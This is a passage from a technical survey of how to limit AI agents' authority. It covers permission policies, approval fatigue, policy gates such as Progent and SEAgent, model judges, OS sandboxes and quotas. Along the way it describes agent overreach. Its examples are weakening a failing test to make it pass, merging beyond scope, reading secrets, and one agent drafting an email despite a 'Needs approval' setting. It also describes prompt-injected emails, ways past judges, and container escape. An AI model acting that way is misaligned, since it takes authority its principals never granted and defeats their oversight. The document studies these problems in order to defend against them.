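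*RATION* (2026) combines the limits stated in a request with defaults for that type of task. A model extracts the stated limits and ties them to particular tools and arguments. The defaults cap the total number of tool calls, the number that write or execute something, and the amount of text the model processes. These caps could stop an agent that takes on a much larger job than it was given, but not one that reads a single wrong file.

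AuthBench tests how well models infer the permissions a task needs. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic command-line tasks and asked which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. Human reviewers had checked the correct answers. Leading models often left out permissions the task required while also granting unnecessary or sensitive access. A policy with both errors stops the task and still exposes data. Making the model more cautious or more generous overall would only trade one error for the other.

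More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, either writing broad policies that exposed too much or tight ones that broke the task. The researchers therefore split the job into two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then checks whether the task justifies each entry and how sensitive the entry is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 per cent for models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful against every model tested.

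Training can move some of this judgement into the agent. Tu and Tu reduced excess authority in a small model with a method that scores each run from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing things, executing code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect and persistence. Each training task has a value on each dimension that is enough to complete it, and a run is penalised only for the amount by which it exceeds that value. For example, if a task allows 0.4 for changes and 0 for secrets, and a run scores 0.3 and 0.6, its excess is 0 for changes and 0.6 for secrets. The unused allowance for changes does not offset the secret it read. Blocked attempts also count, so the agent gains nothing by relying on the gate to catch it.

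On 500 held-out tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.36 to 98.48 per cent. But on ToolPrivBench, the independent test of whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools, the trained model still chose them in 45.0 per cent of scenarios, compared with 45.2 per cent before training. An explicit instruction to use the least privilege lowered the rates to 37.9 per cent with training and 41.2 per cent without. After a further 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, the rate was 38.05 per cent without the instruction and 26.65 per cent with it. So the restraint seems to depend on training tasks that resemble the real ones. Training also leaves the original policy problem in place, because someone has to decide how much authority is sufficient for each training task.

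### Approval of each action as it arises

With case-by-case approval, the person who knows the task sees each concrete action before it happens, so in principle nobody has to predict the agent's actions. But people tend to say yes because the requests are frequent and most are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

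Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. On its own, this is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests probably deserved approval. In a more informative test, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, according to the software blog Hyrax, which summarised Anthropic's data. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that judges each action, stopped 89 per cent.

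Anthropic published these results to support making its own reviewer the default, and other tests have been less favourable. Tu and Tu cite an external test in which an earlier version of the reviewer missed up to 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. In that test, 36.8 per cent of actions fell outside the reviewer's scope.

Users do look more closely at some requests. Hyrax also reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. Some of those rejections surely concern quality more than safety, but the rate suggests that people might examine one policy before the work starts more carefully than fifty prompts during it.

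Similar evidence comes from reviews of finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed pull requests written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65 per cent became more likely to approve. Improvements in the agents could explain part of this, but an analysis of the effort reviewers put into their comments pointed more towards habituation.

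The approval prompt may also lack the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

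Many products still make users choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer they cannot inspect. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found this pattern across five commercial agents. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the permission was set to "Needs approval". None of the 21 research proposals they surveyed combined low effort for users, formally precise rules, and enforcement that never depends on a model's judgement.

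### An experiment on rules that users write

Rules that users write in advance could reduce the number of prompts while leaving the decisions with the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 in a preregistered experiment, with the analysis plan recorded before data collection began. The analysis included 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in email, travel and banking. Eleven were needed for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

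One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Case-by-case approval | Automatic review | User-written rules |
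|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Mean time spent on decisions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

User-written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. They blocked 39.6% of it, compared with 59.6% under case-by-case approval. The odds of blocking (the share blocked divided by the share let through) were therefore about 0.66 and 1.48, a ratio of 0.44. Yan reports a lower odds ratio, 0.349, because the statistical model accounts for differences between participants and between actions, which usually moves an odds ratio further from 1.

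The odds ratio of 0.349 therefore does not mean that the rules blocked 65 per cent less overreach. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), or about 1.4 of the seven excessive actions per person. Compared with automatic review, the odds ratio was 0.464 and the difference was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), or about one action per person. This difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

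The two more protective methods still let through most of the needed actions, 94.1 per cent with case-by-case approval and 96.9 per cent with automatic review. The rate was also high with user-written rules, where "never" rules blocked only 11 of the 385 needed actions. These rules cut prompts by about 40 per cent compared with case-by-case approval, but after counting setup time they saved about 13 seconds, which could be due to chance.

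Most of the overreach that got through did so because participants approved it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions when asked. "Allow" rules let through only 15 more. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach in the simulation and none of the needed actions, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They could not have known its effect when they set the rules, and broad categories make it hard to commit to "allow" or "never".

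The experiment does not show why participants in this group approved more when asked. It also provides little evidence about automatic reviewers that miss overreach, because the model in the second group referred all seven excessive actions to the user. It is also debatable whether an action is excessive once the user has agreed to it. In the rules group, all 31 participants who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and they may have wanted it. But participants in that group approved 24 of 56 excessive actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, so not every approval reflected a settled preference.

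No real money or data was at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although those recruited before that showed a similar gap of 25 points. An "ask" rule protects users only if they pay attention when asked. Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated answers and propose narrower rules for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones.

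### A policy for the repair agent

For the invented agent that has to repair one failing test, a policy in plain rules might read:

1. The agent may read any file in the repository.
2. It may create one branch and change files on that branch.
3. It may run the repository's tests in a sandbox without network access.
4. It may open one pull request from that branch.
5. It must ask the developer before changing the failing test itself.
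6. It may do nothing else, including merging, deploying, reading secrets and editing this policy.
7. All these permissions end when the pull request is open.

Most of the decisions are made in advance. The single "ask" rule covers a case that is rare and hard to judge beforehand. The test may be wrong, but the agent could also weaken it to make it pass. The developer is more likely to pay attention to this one question than to a prompt for every command.

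The rule "The agent may change only the file named in the error message" looks cautious but is too tight. That file is often the test, while the fault is in the code being tested. The agent could then make the test pass only by altering the test, which is the worst repair. If the developer refuses that change, the agent is stuck until someone with the authority widens the policy.

The rule "The agent may make any change to the repository that is needed to fix the test" would be too loose. The gate cannot check what is "needed", so it would have to allow every change or accept the agent's judgement. Because the test will keep failing on the main branch until someone merges the repair, an agent could reasonably conclude that merging is needed. Rule 2 avoids this by naming the branch.

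## Checking each tool call against the policy

The seven rules for the repair agent have no effect until a gate applies them to the agent's actions. The gate usually checks each tool call, which is structured data containing a tool's name and a value for each of its arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking there. The first is that ordinary code can compare a name and typed values with a rule exactly, which it cannot do with a model's reasoning. The second is that all of an agent's outside effects pass through tool calls, but this is true only if the agent has no other route, such as a command shell.

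### Two calls by the repair agent

A call goes through five steps:

1. The model produces the call, for example to edit a file.
2. The runtime attaches the identity of the agent and its principal from its own records. If the model supplied the identity, text that steers the model could change it.
3. The gate works out which resource the arguments refer to. One file can have several names, so the gate has to reduce them to a standard form before comparing anything.
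4. The gate evaluates the rules.
5. The gate lets the call through, refuses it, or holds it until a person answers.

Suppose the failing test is in `tests/test_login.py` and the fault is in `src/login.py`. In a simplified version of Progent's rule language, part of the policy could be:

```
forbid edit_file when path == "tests/test_login.py", fallback: ask the user
allow edit_file when branch == "agent/fix-login"
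allow open_pull_request when source == "agent/fix-login"
```

The agent first calls `edit_file` on `src/login.py` in its own branch. Progent selects the rules for that tool, puts the "forbid" rules first and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. The "forbid" rule covers a different path, so it does not apply. The "allow" rule matches the branch, and the runtime makes the edit. If the agent had tried to edit the test, the "forbid" rule would have matched first, and Progent would have asked the developer. If the "allow" rules came first, the agent could have weakened the test without asking anyone.

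The agent then calls `merge_pull_request`. Progent refuses any call that no rule allows, and no rule mentions this tool, so the merge fails even if the policy's writer never considered merging. The agent receives an error message that gives the reason and, by default, encourages it to continue the task with other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish harmless work, but it can also lead the agent to look for another way to make a forbidden merge.

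### Progent: approval for every loosening

In Progent a model writes the initial policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the objection that a malicious tool result could lead such an update to relax the rules. The May 2026 version of Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

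A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. An update that adds even one call needs approval, including when it removes others.

These sets can be too large to list, so Progent turns both policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If none exists, the update only tightens the policy. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement".

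In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, which includes sending a summary on the messaging service Slack. Adding the Slack tool requires approval, but restricting it to the user's own account does not. Another email tells the agent to forward the whole inbox. The model may follow this instruction and propose adding the tool for sending email, but the solver reports an expansion and the approver can refuse.

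Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of planted instructions, using GPT-4o both as the agent and as the policy writer. Attack success fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, travel and messaging, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. The agents' success on their legitimate tasks stayed about the same. In these runs they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing and the reduction came from the rules the model wrote. A policy written from the request alone and never updated already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent, and careful human review of policies brought it to zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to approve or reject.

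An organisation can also place fixed rules above the generated ones. If a fixed rule forbids reading the secrets store, no generated rule can permit it. Shi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two layers together never allow a call that the fixed layer alone would not allow. Their published procedure doesn't guarantee this, because a call that the fixed rules don't mention goes on to the generated policy, which may allow it. The organisation therefore has to write an explicit rule against anything it wants to ban.

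### SEAgent: labels and the path of information

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from a formal definition of what a gate should stop. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions, arguments included, that fulfils a user's request q. An agent commits privilege escalation if, in any state of the run, it produces an action τ such that

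τ ∉ T_q.

Messages to other agents also count as actions. The definition is stricter than that of autonomy escalation because an unnecessary read counts even if the principal permitted it.

No gate can apply this definition directly, because T_q is not known in advance. Some requests also have more than one minimal set. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to, but the benchmarks of unprompted overreach show agents escalating without it.

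Their system, SEAgent, uses labels in place of T_q. Each tool has five labels: whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether its output is trusted or unfiltered; and whether that output is personal. Control is mandatory, so the agent cannot override these labels or the rules about them. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to which others. Each rule specifies a path through this graph and a condition on the labels along it. The most important rule blocks any write or execution of at least moderate sensitivity if unfiltered information from an external tool has reached the agent.

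Suppose the repair agent has read only local files when it tries to merge. SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, and none of the four policies that Ji and colleagues tested matches this one, so the merge goes through. If the agent has read a public web page about the bug, SEAgent refuses the merge, but it also refuses the edit to `src/login.py` if the editing tool is labelled moderately sensitive. These rules can stop injected instructions without using any information about the task. They do not express the task's own limits, so an administrator would have to add a rule against merging. Allowing calls by default also departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

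On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent 39.14 per cent of the time and against SEAgent never. Ji and colleagues measured false refusals on a different benchmark, API-Bank, after condensing its conversations into single requests:

| Tools needed | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAgent | Harmless tasks refused by SEAgent | Time, unprotected | Time, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
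| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% | 10.80 s | 9.00 s |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% | 10.43 s | 11.16 s |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% | 15.54 s | 12.79 s |

The zero on AgentDojo is hard to interpret because the two measurements come from different tasks. A gate that refused every action after the agent had read anything from outside would also score zero there. The 5.13 per cent represents only two tasks, and in both the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that would again allow the attacks that the rule blocks.

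The policy check took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. Most of the overhead comes from SEAgent's memory component, which clears the agent's context after each round and uses a model to select which earlier entries to restore. In a test with this component enabled, SEAgent took 5.79 seconds on one-tool tasks, against 1.83 for the unprotected agent, and used about 35 per cent more tokens. Its correctness was 68.29 per cent overall, against 72.97 per cent for the unprotected agent. On two-tool tasks, its correctness was 50.00 per cent, against 74.39 per cent.

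### Agent libOS: conditions that cannot replace one another

Some agents write their own tools, load new skills or start further agents, which makes a list of rules about named tools go out of date. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, therefore places the check lower down, in the code that touches the file, repository or remote service. A new tool changes what the agent can ask for, but it reaches the resource through the same check. For a process p and a request r, the condition is, with the terms renamed:

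admit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ token(p, r) ∧ ceiling(p, r) ∧ approval(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ operation(r)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so every condition must hold. The process must be running and must hold a capability token for the resource. The request must fall under the task's ceiling, a limit set for the current job. A fixed rule or a person must approve the request, and the budget must cover it. The runtime must carry it out through a defined operation.

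If the repair agent's token permits merging because other jobs need it, the merge passes the token condition. But the runtime still blocks it, because the ceiling for this task covers only edits to one branch and one pull request. The developer can't allow the merge by clicking "approve", because approval is a separate condition and doesn't raise the ceiling. The edit to `src/login.py` passes if budget remains. Before starting an action, the runtime can reserve the most the action could use, then adjust the budget afterwards to reflect what it actually used.

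What a tool call can do depends heavily on its arguments, as Zhang shows with Git, the program that records a repository's history. Git's options and settings can select programs to run or places to send data, so a gate that permits "git" with any arguments can let an agent run other programs or send data elsewhere. Agent libOS instead offers a fixed set of Git operations. A request to change the repository must include a fingerprint of the state the agent last read, and the runtime refuses the request if the state has changed since.

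However, the ceiling restricts the agent only if someone writes one. An empty list forbids everything, but a field left out imposes no limit, so an administrator who forgets to set a limit gets the permissive result. The trusted computing base is also far too large to verify as Anderson's third requirement demands, since it includes the Python interpreter, the database, the host operating system and the code that connects to each service.

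In Zhang's 33 scripted tasks, 119 effects occurred, none of them unauthorised, and the runtime refused no permitted action. With a simpler gate that asked for confirmation at the level of the tool, 20 of 64 effects were unauthorised. Zhang wrote both the tasks and the simplified systems used for comparison, so the results mainly confirm that the code works as designed. Removing the approval condition also let through no unauthorised effects, so these tasks cannot show what approval adds. In Zhang's main test with a real model, all 12 runs across four kinds of workflow were safe, but a system that failed in one run out of five would still produce 12 safe runs about 7 per cent of the time.

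### A judge that is right 99 per cent of the time

Progent, SEAgent and Agent libOS all use ordinary code to make the final decision. The alternative is to have a model read the proposed action and the policy and judge whether they agree. This makes the model part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that the system's security depends on, so that base becomes probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with the processor's no-execute bit, which prevents memory marked as data from running as instructions. Other defences can build on the bit because it works every time.

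If a judge decides each forbidden request correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that it gets 100 such requests right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance that it lets at least one through is therefore about 63 per cent. That chance passes one half at the 69th request. To keep the risk over 100 requests below 1 per cent, the judge could err only about once in 10,000 decisions. If it were right 89 per cent of the time, the rate Anthropic reported for its automatic reviewer, the chance of missing at least one of only 20 dangerous commands would be about 90 per cent.

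The formula's doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. A judge that misreads one kind of request tends to misread it again, so errors cluster. In ordinary work, this makes a run of 100 calls without an error more likely than the formula implies. Under attack, it makes matters worse, because an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the judge can reuse it.

Ordinary code also fails, and a model may have written the rules or labels it uses. But a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time, and a person can inspect it before the agent starts and fix it permanently. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a probabilistic base, and suggest checking a model's decisions against reliable outside information.

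### Permission or appearance

A judge might also base its decision on the type of operation rather than on whether it was authorised. A refund looks the same whether the employee's authority to issue it is active or revoked, so a judge that has only learned that refunds are usually fine will get half of such cases wrong. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests this with a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps one operation fixed, down to the amount and the recipient, and changes only the evidence about who authorised it, giving two lawful and two forbidden versions. Three experts labelled all 200 versions independently, and all three agreed on 186.

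The researchers tested eight guardrails (models or programs that screen an agent's actions) on 160 of these cases:

| Guardrail | Forbidden actions allowed, of 80 | Lawful actions allowed, of 80 | No usable decision, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
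| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Two guardrails followed the authorisation perfectly. Qwen3Guard, which sorts text by fixed categories of harmful content, judged the operation by how it looked and allowed nearly everything. Jing and colleagues included it as a control, and its result suggests that a content filter should not be used as an access check.

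Even the perfect scores do not establish much more than 99 per cent reliability, because a judge that reliable would get all 160 cases right about one time in five if its errors were independent. A second test separated the two leaders. It used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that decide access from formal rules. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1 per cent, with one wrong approval and ten false refusals. Safeguard was right on 84.2 per cent and refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. For example, it denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted because it missed the chain of rules that gave her access. OpenFGA and Cedar supplied the correct answers for this test, so there is no reason to have a model decide when a policy is already written as formal rules.

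The study also shows that a blocked action is weak evidence of the model's good judgement. In one run where Qwen3.5-9B had to fill in a structured form, it let through none of the 80 forbidden actions but completed only 10 of 80 lawful ones. The gate blocked 58 of the forbidden actions because it could not parse the model's output, and only 22 because the model had refused them. Blocking was the right response to the broken output. When Jing and colleagues forced the output into a valid format, the same model completed 71 lawful actions and still allowed no forbidden ones, although in later runs it allowed up to six.

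### Rules that cannot read meaning

Defenders of model judges reply that fixed rules can't account for meaning. A rule can limit an email to one recipient, but it can't determine whether the email contains a meeting time or the customer list. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. If the repair agent removed a password check from `src/login.py` to make the test pass, the edit would satisfy every rule in its policy.

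The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify giving the judge the power to allow actions. In Agent libOS, an optional classifier can send a request to a person or veto certain automatic approvals, but it cannot supply a missing permission. Someone who fools it can therefore do only what the fixed rules already allow. A judge used this way still blocks some useful work. On the 1,215 formal requests, adding Safeguard as a second reviewer after Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval but also refused 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed. This trade-off makes sense for deploying software or moving money, but much less sense for reading files.

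### Clicks, requests and intentions

Rules on tool calls depend on each call having a clear meaning, and a browser agent's clicks don't have one. The same click can merge a change or cancel the merge, depending on the page. Shi and colleagues suggest that future rules might restrict such an agent to a region of the screen, but a rule like that could stop working if the website moved its buttons.

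A rule about intentions, such as "Do only what helps to repair the test", is close to what the developer wants but hard to check, because no part of the call records the agent's purpose. The gate would have to rely on the model's own explanation or another model's guess. Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the events a monitor can observe and what those events mean.

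The practical answer is to check the policy at a level in between. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages a browser sends to a website. Whatever sequence of clicks leads to a merge, the browser eventually has to send the site a request to merge a particular change, and ceLLMate can use a rule to block that request. For this to work, the site's developers must describe what each kind of request does.

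Two other designs, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write its plan as a program, which ordinary code can analyse before it runs. This requires tools with clear meanings, and the source of each argument also matters. In a test by Ji and colleagues, CaMeL's planned sequence of calls stayed correct, but that did not protect an argument whose value came from untrusted text. The semantic gap is extreme for a command shell, because the gate receives one tool name and a line of text that can be almost any program.

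## Closing the other ways to run code and use machine resources

The repair agent's policy lets it edit `src/login.py` and run the tests. Together, these permissions let it run almost any code, because the test runner executes the edited file with the permissions of the account that started the tests. The tool-call gate correctly allows both calls because the policy permits each one.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's AI red team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses), recommends that the operating system enforce the limits on an agent. An application can inspect a tool call and its arguments beforehand, but once the call starts another program, the application cannot see or control that program. The operating system can apply the limits to every process, however it started.

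A running program acts on the machine through system calls. On Linux these include `open` and `read` for files, `socket` and `connect` for network connections, and `fork` and `execve` for starting processes. *AgenticOS* describes these calls as neutral in isolation but extremely powerful in combination. A test suite may need all six, because it reads files, starts helper processes and sometimes connects to a local database. A program that copies private files to a stranger's server uses the same six. Banning individual calls therefore can't block the second program while allowing the first, so the limits also have to cover which files a program can open, which destinations it can connect to and how much of the machine's resources it can use.

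### Layers beneath the tool call

The oldest layer is the user account. The kernel records an owner and permissions for each file and checks them against the account of any process that requests access. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for one developer's laptop in which the agent has its own account. The kernel can then deny the agent access to the developer's private files and apply separate network rules to it. This causes almost no slowdown, but someone has to arrange shared access to the project, and the agent can still read any file that is open to every account.

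A system-call filter is a small set of rules that the kernel applies to each system call before carrying it out. Linux's version, seccomp-bpf, can check which call a process is making and the numbers it passes. This works well for banning calls that no test needs, but not for rules about file names, because the name is in the process's own memory and could change after the filter checks the call and before the kernel uses the name.

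Landlock, another part of Linux, handles file names better. A process gives the kernel a list of folders it may read or write and network ports it may use. After that, neither the process nor any program it starts can widen the list. The process doesn't need administrator rights to do this.

*Sandlock* combines the two. It turns fixed rules into Landlock and seccomp rules, and a supervisor process outside the sandbox makes the decisions that depend on what happens during the run. For example, when an agent installs packages and then runs a test, the supervisor can detect the start of the test and withdraw network access for the rest of the run. *Sandlock* warns that the protection comes from withdrawing access, not from recognising the command by name, since a program can run under another name. The system also fails closed, so it does not start on a version of Linux that lacks the features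 it needs.

Linux namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the machine's processes, folders and network devices. Containers combine namespaces with resource limits and a packaged set of files. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that all containers on a machine share its kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel can let code escape its container. The paper recommends two stronger options for agents that run code they have written. One is gVisor, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls, so fewer of them reach the real kernel. The other is Kata Containers, which puts each workload in a small virtual machine.

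A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. An agent that took over this kernel would still have to get past the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that presents the kernel with simulated hardware. For this reason, *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, uses a microVM, a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly and offer little to attack.

The start-up times below come from *Sandlock*. The paper describes timing only Docker (the most widely used container software) and Sandlock itself, so the other values are rough.

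| Layer | What it can restrict | Start-up | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Files, by owner and permission | Negligible | Host kernel, permissions on every file |
| Landlock and seccomp, through Sandlock | Folders, network destinations, system calls | 6 ms | Host kernel, Sandlock's supervisor |
| Docker container | Which files, processes and networks exist for the program | 300 ms | Host kernel, container software |
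| gVisor | The same, with fewer calls reaching the host | 200 ms | gVisor, a smaller part of the host kernel |
| Firecracker microVM | Everything that crosses between the machine and its host | 100 ms | Virtual machine monitor, processor |

### What isolation costs and what it leaves out

Start-up time matters most when every command gets a fresh sandbox. Over 100 commands, a 300-millisecond start-up adds 30 seconds, while a 6-millisecond one adds 0.6 seconds. A container that stays open for the whole task starts only once, but that start can take a long time. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of coding tasks, and preparing the container and the agent took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time. The container images were 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes, and the software had to adjust file ownership throughout each one.

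Sandbox overhead affects some kinds of work more than others. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40 per cent slower. Neither mattered much there, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. A test suite that loads thousands of files would slow down more. Sandlock's fixed rules did not measurably slow a database. When its supervisor had to check each network message, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, still far less than a call to a model takes. The test runner pytest worked unmodified once it had access to its temporary folders.

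Isolation can also reduce the number of approvals users have to give. Anthropic's coding agent originally asked for approval before every write, command and network connection. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that adding an operating-system sandbox cut the number of approval requests by 84 per cent.

But that sandbox restricts only shell commands, according to Anthropic's documentation. The built-in file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events) and separate programs that supply extra tools still run directly on the host, so Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work. To cover these too, the user has to start the whole agent inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

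Running an entire agent inside a virtual machine can cause problems. Anthropic first ran its desktop agent, Cowork, this way, and nobody could use it when the virtual machine failed to start. The company then moved the agent's main loop out and left only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also found that their monitoring software could not inspect a virtual machine. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor (its virtual machine software), seccomp and gVisor have been dependable, but that a network proxy it wrote itself failed. A trusted computing base should therefore be well tested as well as small.

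Developers have not settled on one way to restrict coding agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the agents' source code, found five that rely mainly on containers. Agents without containers use safeguards ranging from human supervision to a model that judges each command. Agentless avoids much of the problem because its model only writes text and never runs commands.

NVIDIA's red team requires network limits and two controls on file writes. The agent may not write outside the project folder without approval, and it may not write to its configuration files at all, wherever they are. Only the user may change those files, by hand. The team recommends a separate account and a separate kernel but does not require them. It gives the file controls priority because configuration files can contain commands that later run outside the sandbox. Even a virtual machine offers little protection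 if the agent can leave such a file in a folder shared with the host.

### Quotas on time, memory, processes and money

A program can do damage without reaching any forbidden file, for example by starting copies of itself until the machine stops responding. Linux limits this with cgroups, which cap the processor time, memory and number of processes for each group of processes. *Steerability via constraints* limits its containerised agent to 200 processes and a fixed amount of memory and processor time. Instead of cgroups, Sandlock uses a supervisor that counts new processes and requests for memory. This stops accidents, but Sandlock's designers consider cgroups stronger against code that is trying to exhaust the machine.

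Choosing a memory limit is hard because an agent's memory use varies so much. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded, peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes, depending on the task. In the most extreme case, memory use peaked for only seconds at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times the average of 264. A limit set at that peak leaves over 90 per cent of the reserved memory unused. If the limit is near the average, the kernel kills the process during a test, and the agent may lose everything it has worked out so far.

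Zheng and colleagues propose giving each command its own limit within the agent's overall limit. Their system slows or freezes a command before killing it, and tells the agent to try something smaller. They tested part of this by replaying recorded memory use from three runs. Together the runs needed about 1,233 megabytes, but the machine allowed only 1,100. Ordinary handling killed one run, while slowing the less important ones let all three finish. The test used no live agent, so we don't yet know how useful the messages to the agent are.

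Runaway work can also consist of small, permitted steps. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent executed the same test command three or more consecutive times in 85 per cent of runs with one model and 97 per cent with the other. The longest streak was 56 executions. Most of this repetition is probably ordinary debugging, so a quota on test commands has to leave room for it.

The kernel can't count model tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers measure and price the use of a model. To the kernel, a request to a model is just network traffic, so the runtime or the provider has to keep the count. A token quota catches long loops sooner than a limit on steps does. Suppose that each step adds 5,000 tokens to the agent's context and that the runtime sends the whole context back every time. After n steps the model has read

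5,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens, which is 4.1 million after 40 steps and 16.2 million after 80. Doubling the steps roughly quadruples the reading, although providers often charge less for repeated text. Money that the agent spends through tools, such as payment for rented servers, needs a separate cap at the service that takes the payment.

A "rate limit" or "quota" may cap only the number of requests, not the machine resources each one uses. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists a Google limit of 1,000 code-execution requests per minute. Such a cap protects the service and limits the bill, but one request could still use up all the memory in its session.

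Quotas also limit copies of the agent if all the copies draw on the original's allowance, B, because their total use then can't exceed B. If each copy instead starts with a fresh allowance of B, k copies can use k × B. Cgroups enforce a shared allowance on a single machine, because the processes that an agent starts count towards its group, but they don't cover a copy that the agent starts on another machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a ceiling for the whole collection of copies, a rule on when an agent may copy itself, and a registration for each copy.

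A quota does not stop one small harmful action. Deleting a folder or sending a password takes milliseconds and a few kilobytes, far less than a single test run, so any quota strict enough to block it would also block the tests. Quotas do help a gate that sometimes makes mistakes, because they limit the number of attempts. For the judge that is right 99 per cent of the time, cutting the attempts from 100 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one miss from 63 to 18 per cent.

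### AgenticOS: no general system calls

The layers described so far let the agent make system calls but restrict how it uses them. AgenticOS, a design published in June 2026 by a team mostly at Tencent, would remove general system calls. The agent would run in a closed compartment containing only the operations its task manifest declares. If the manifest doesn't declare network access, the compartment would contain no code for making a connection.

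For the repair agent, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The manifest declares the files the agent may read and write, and the permission to run tests.
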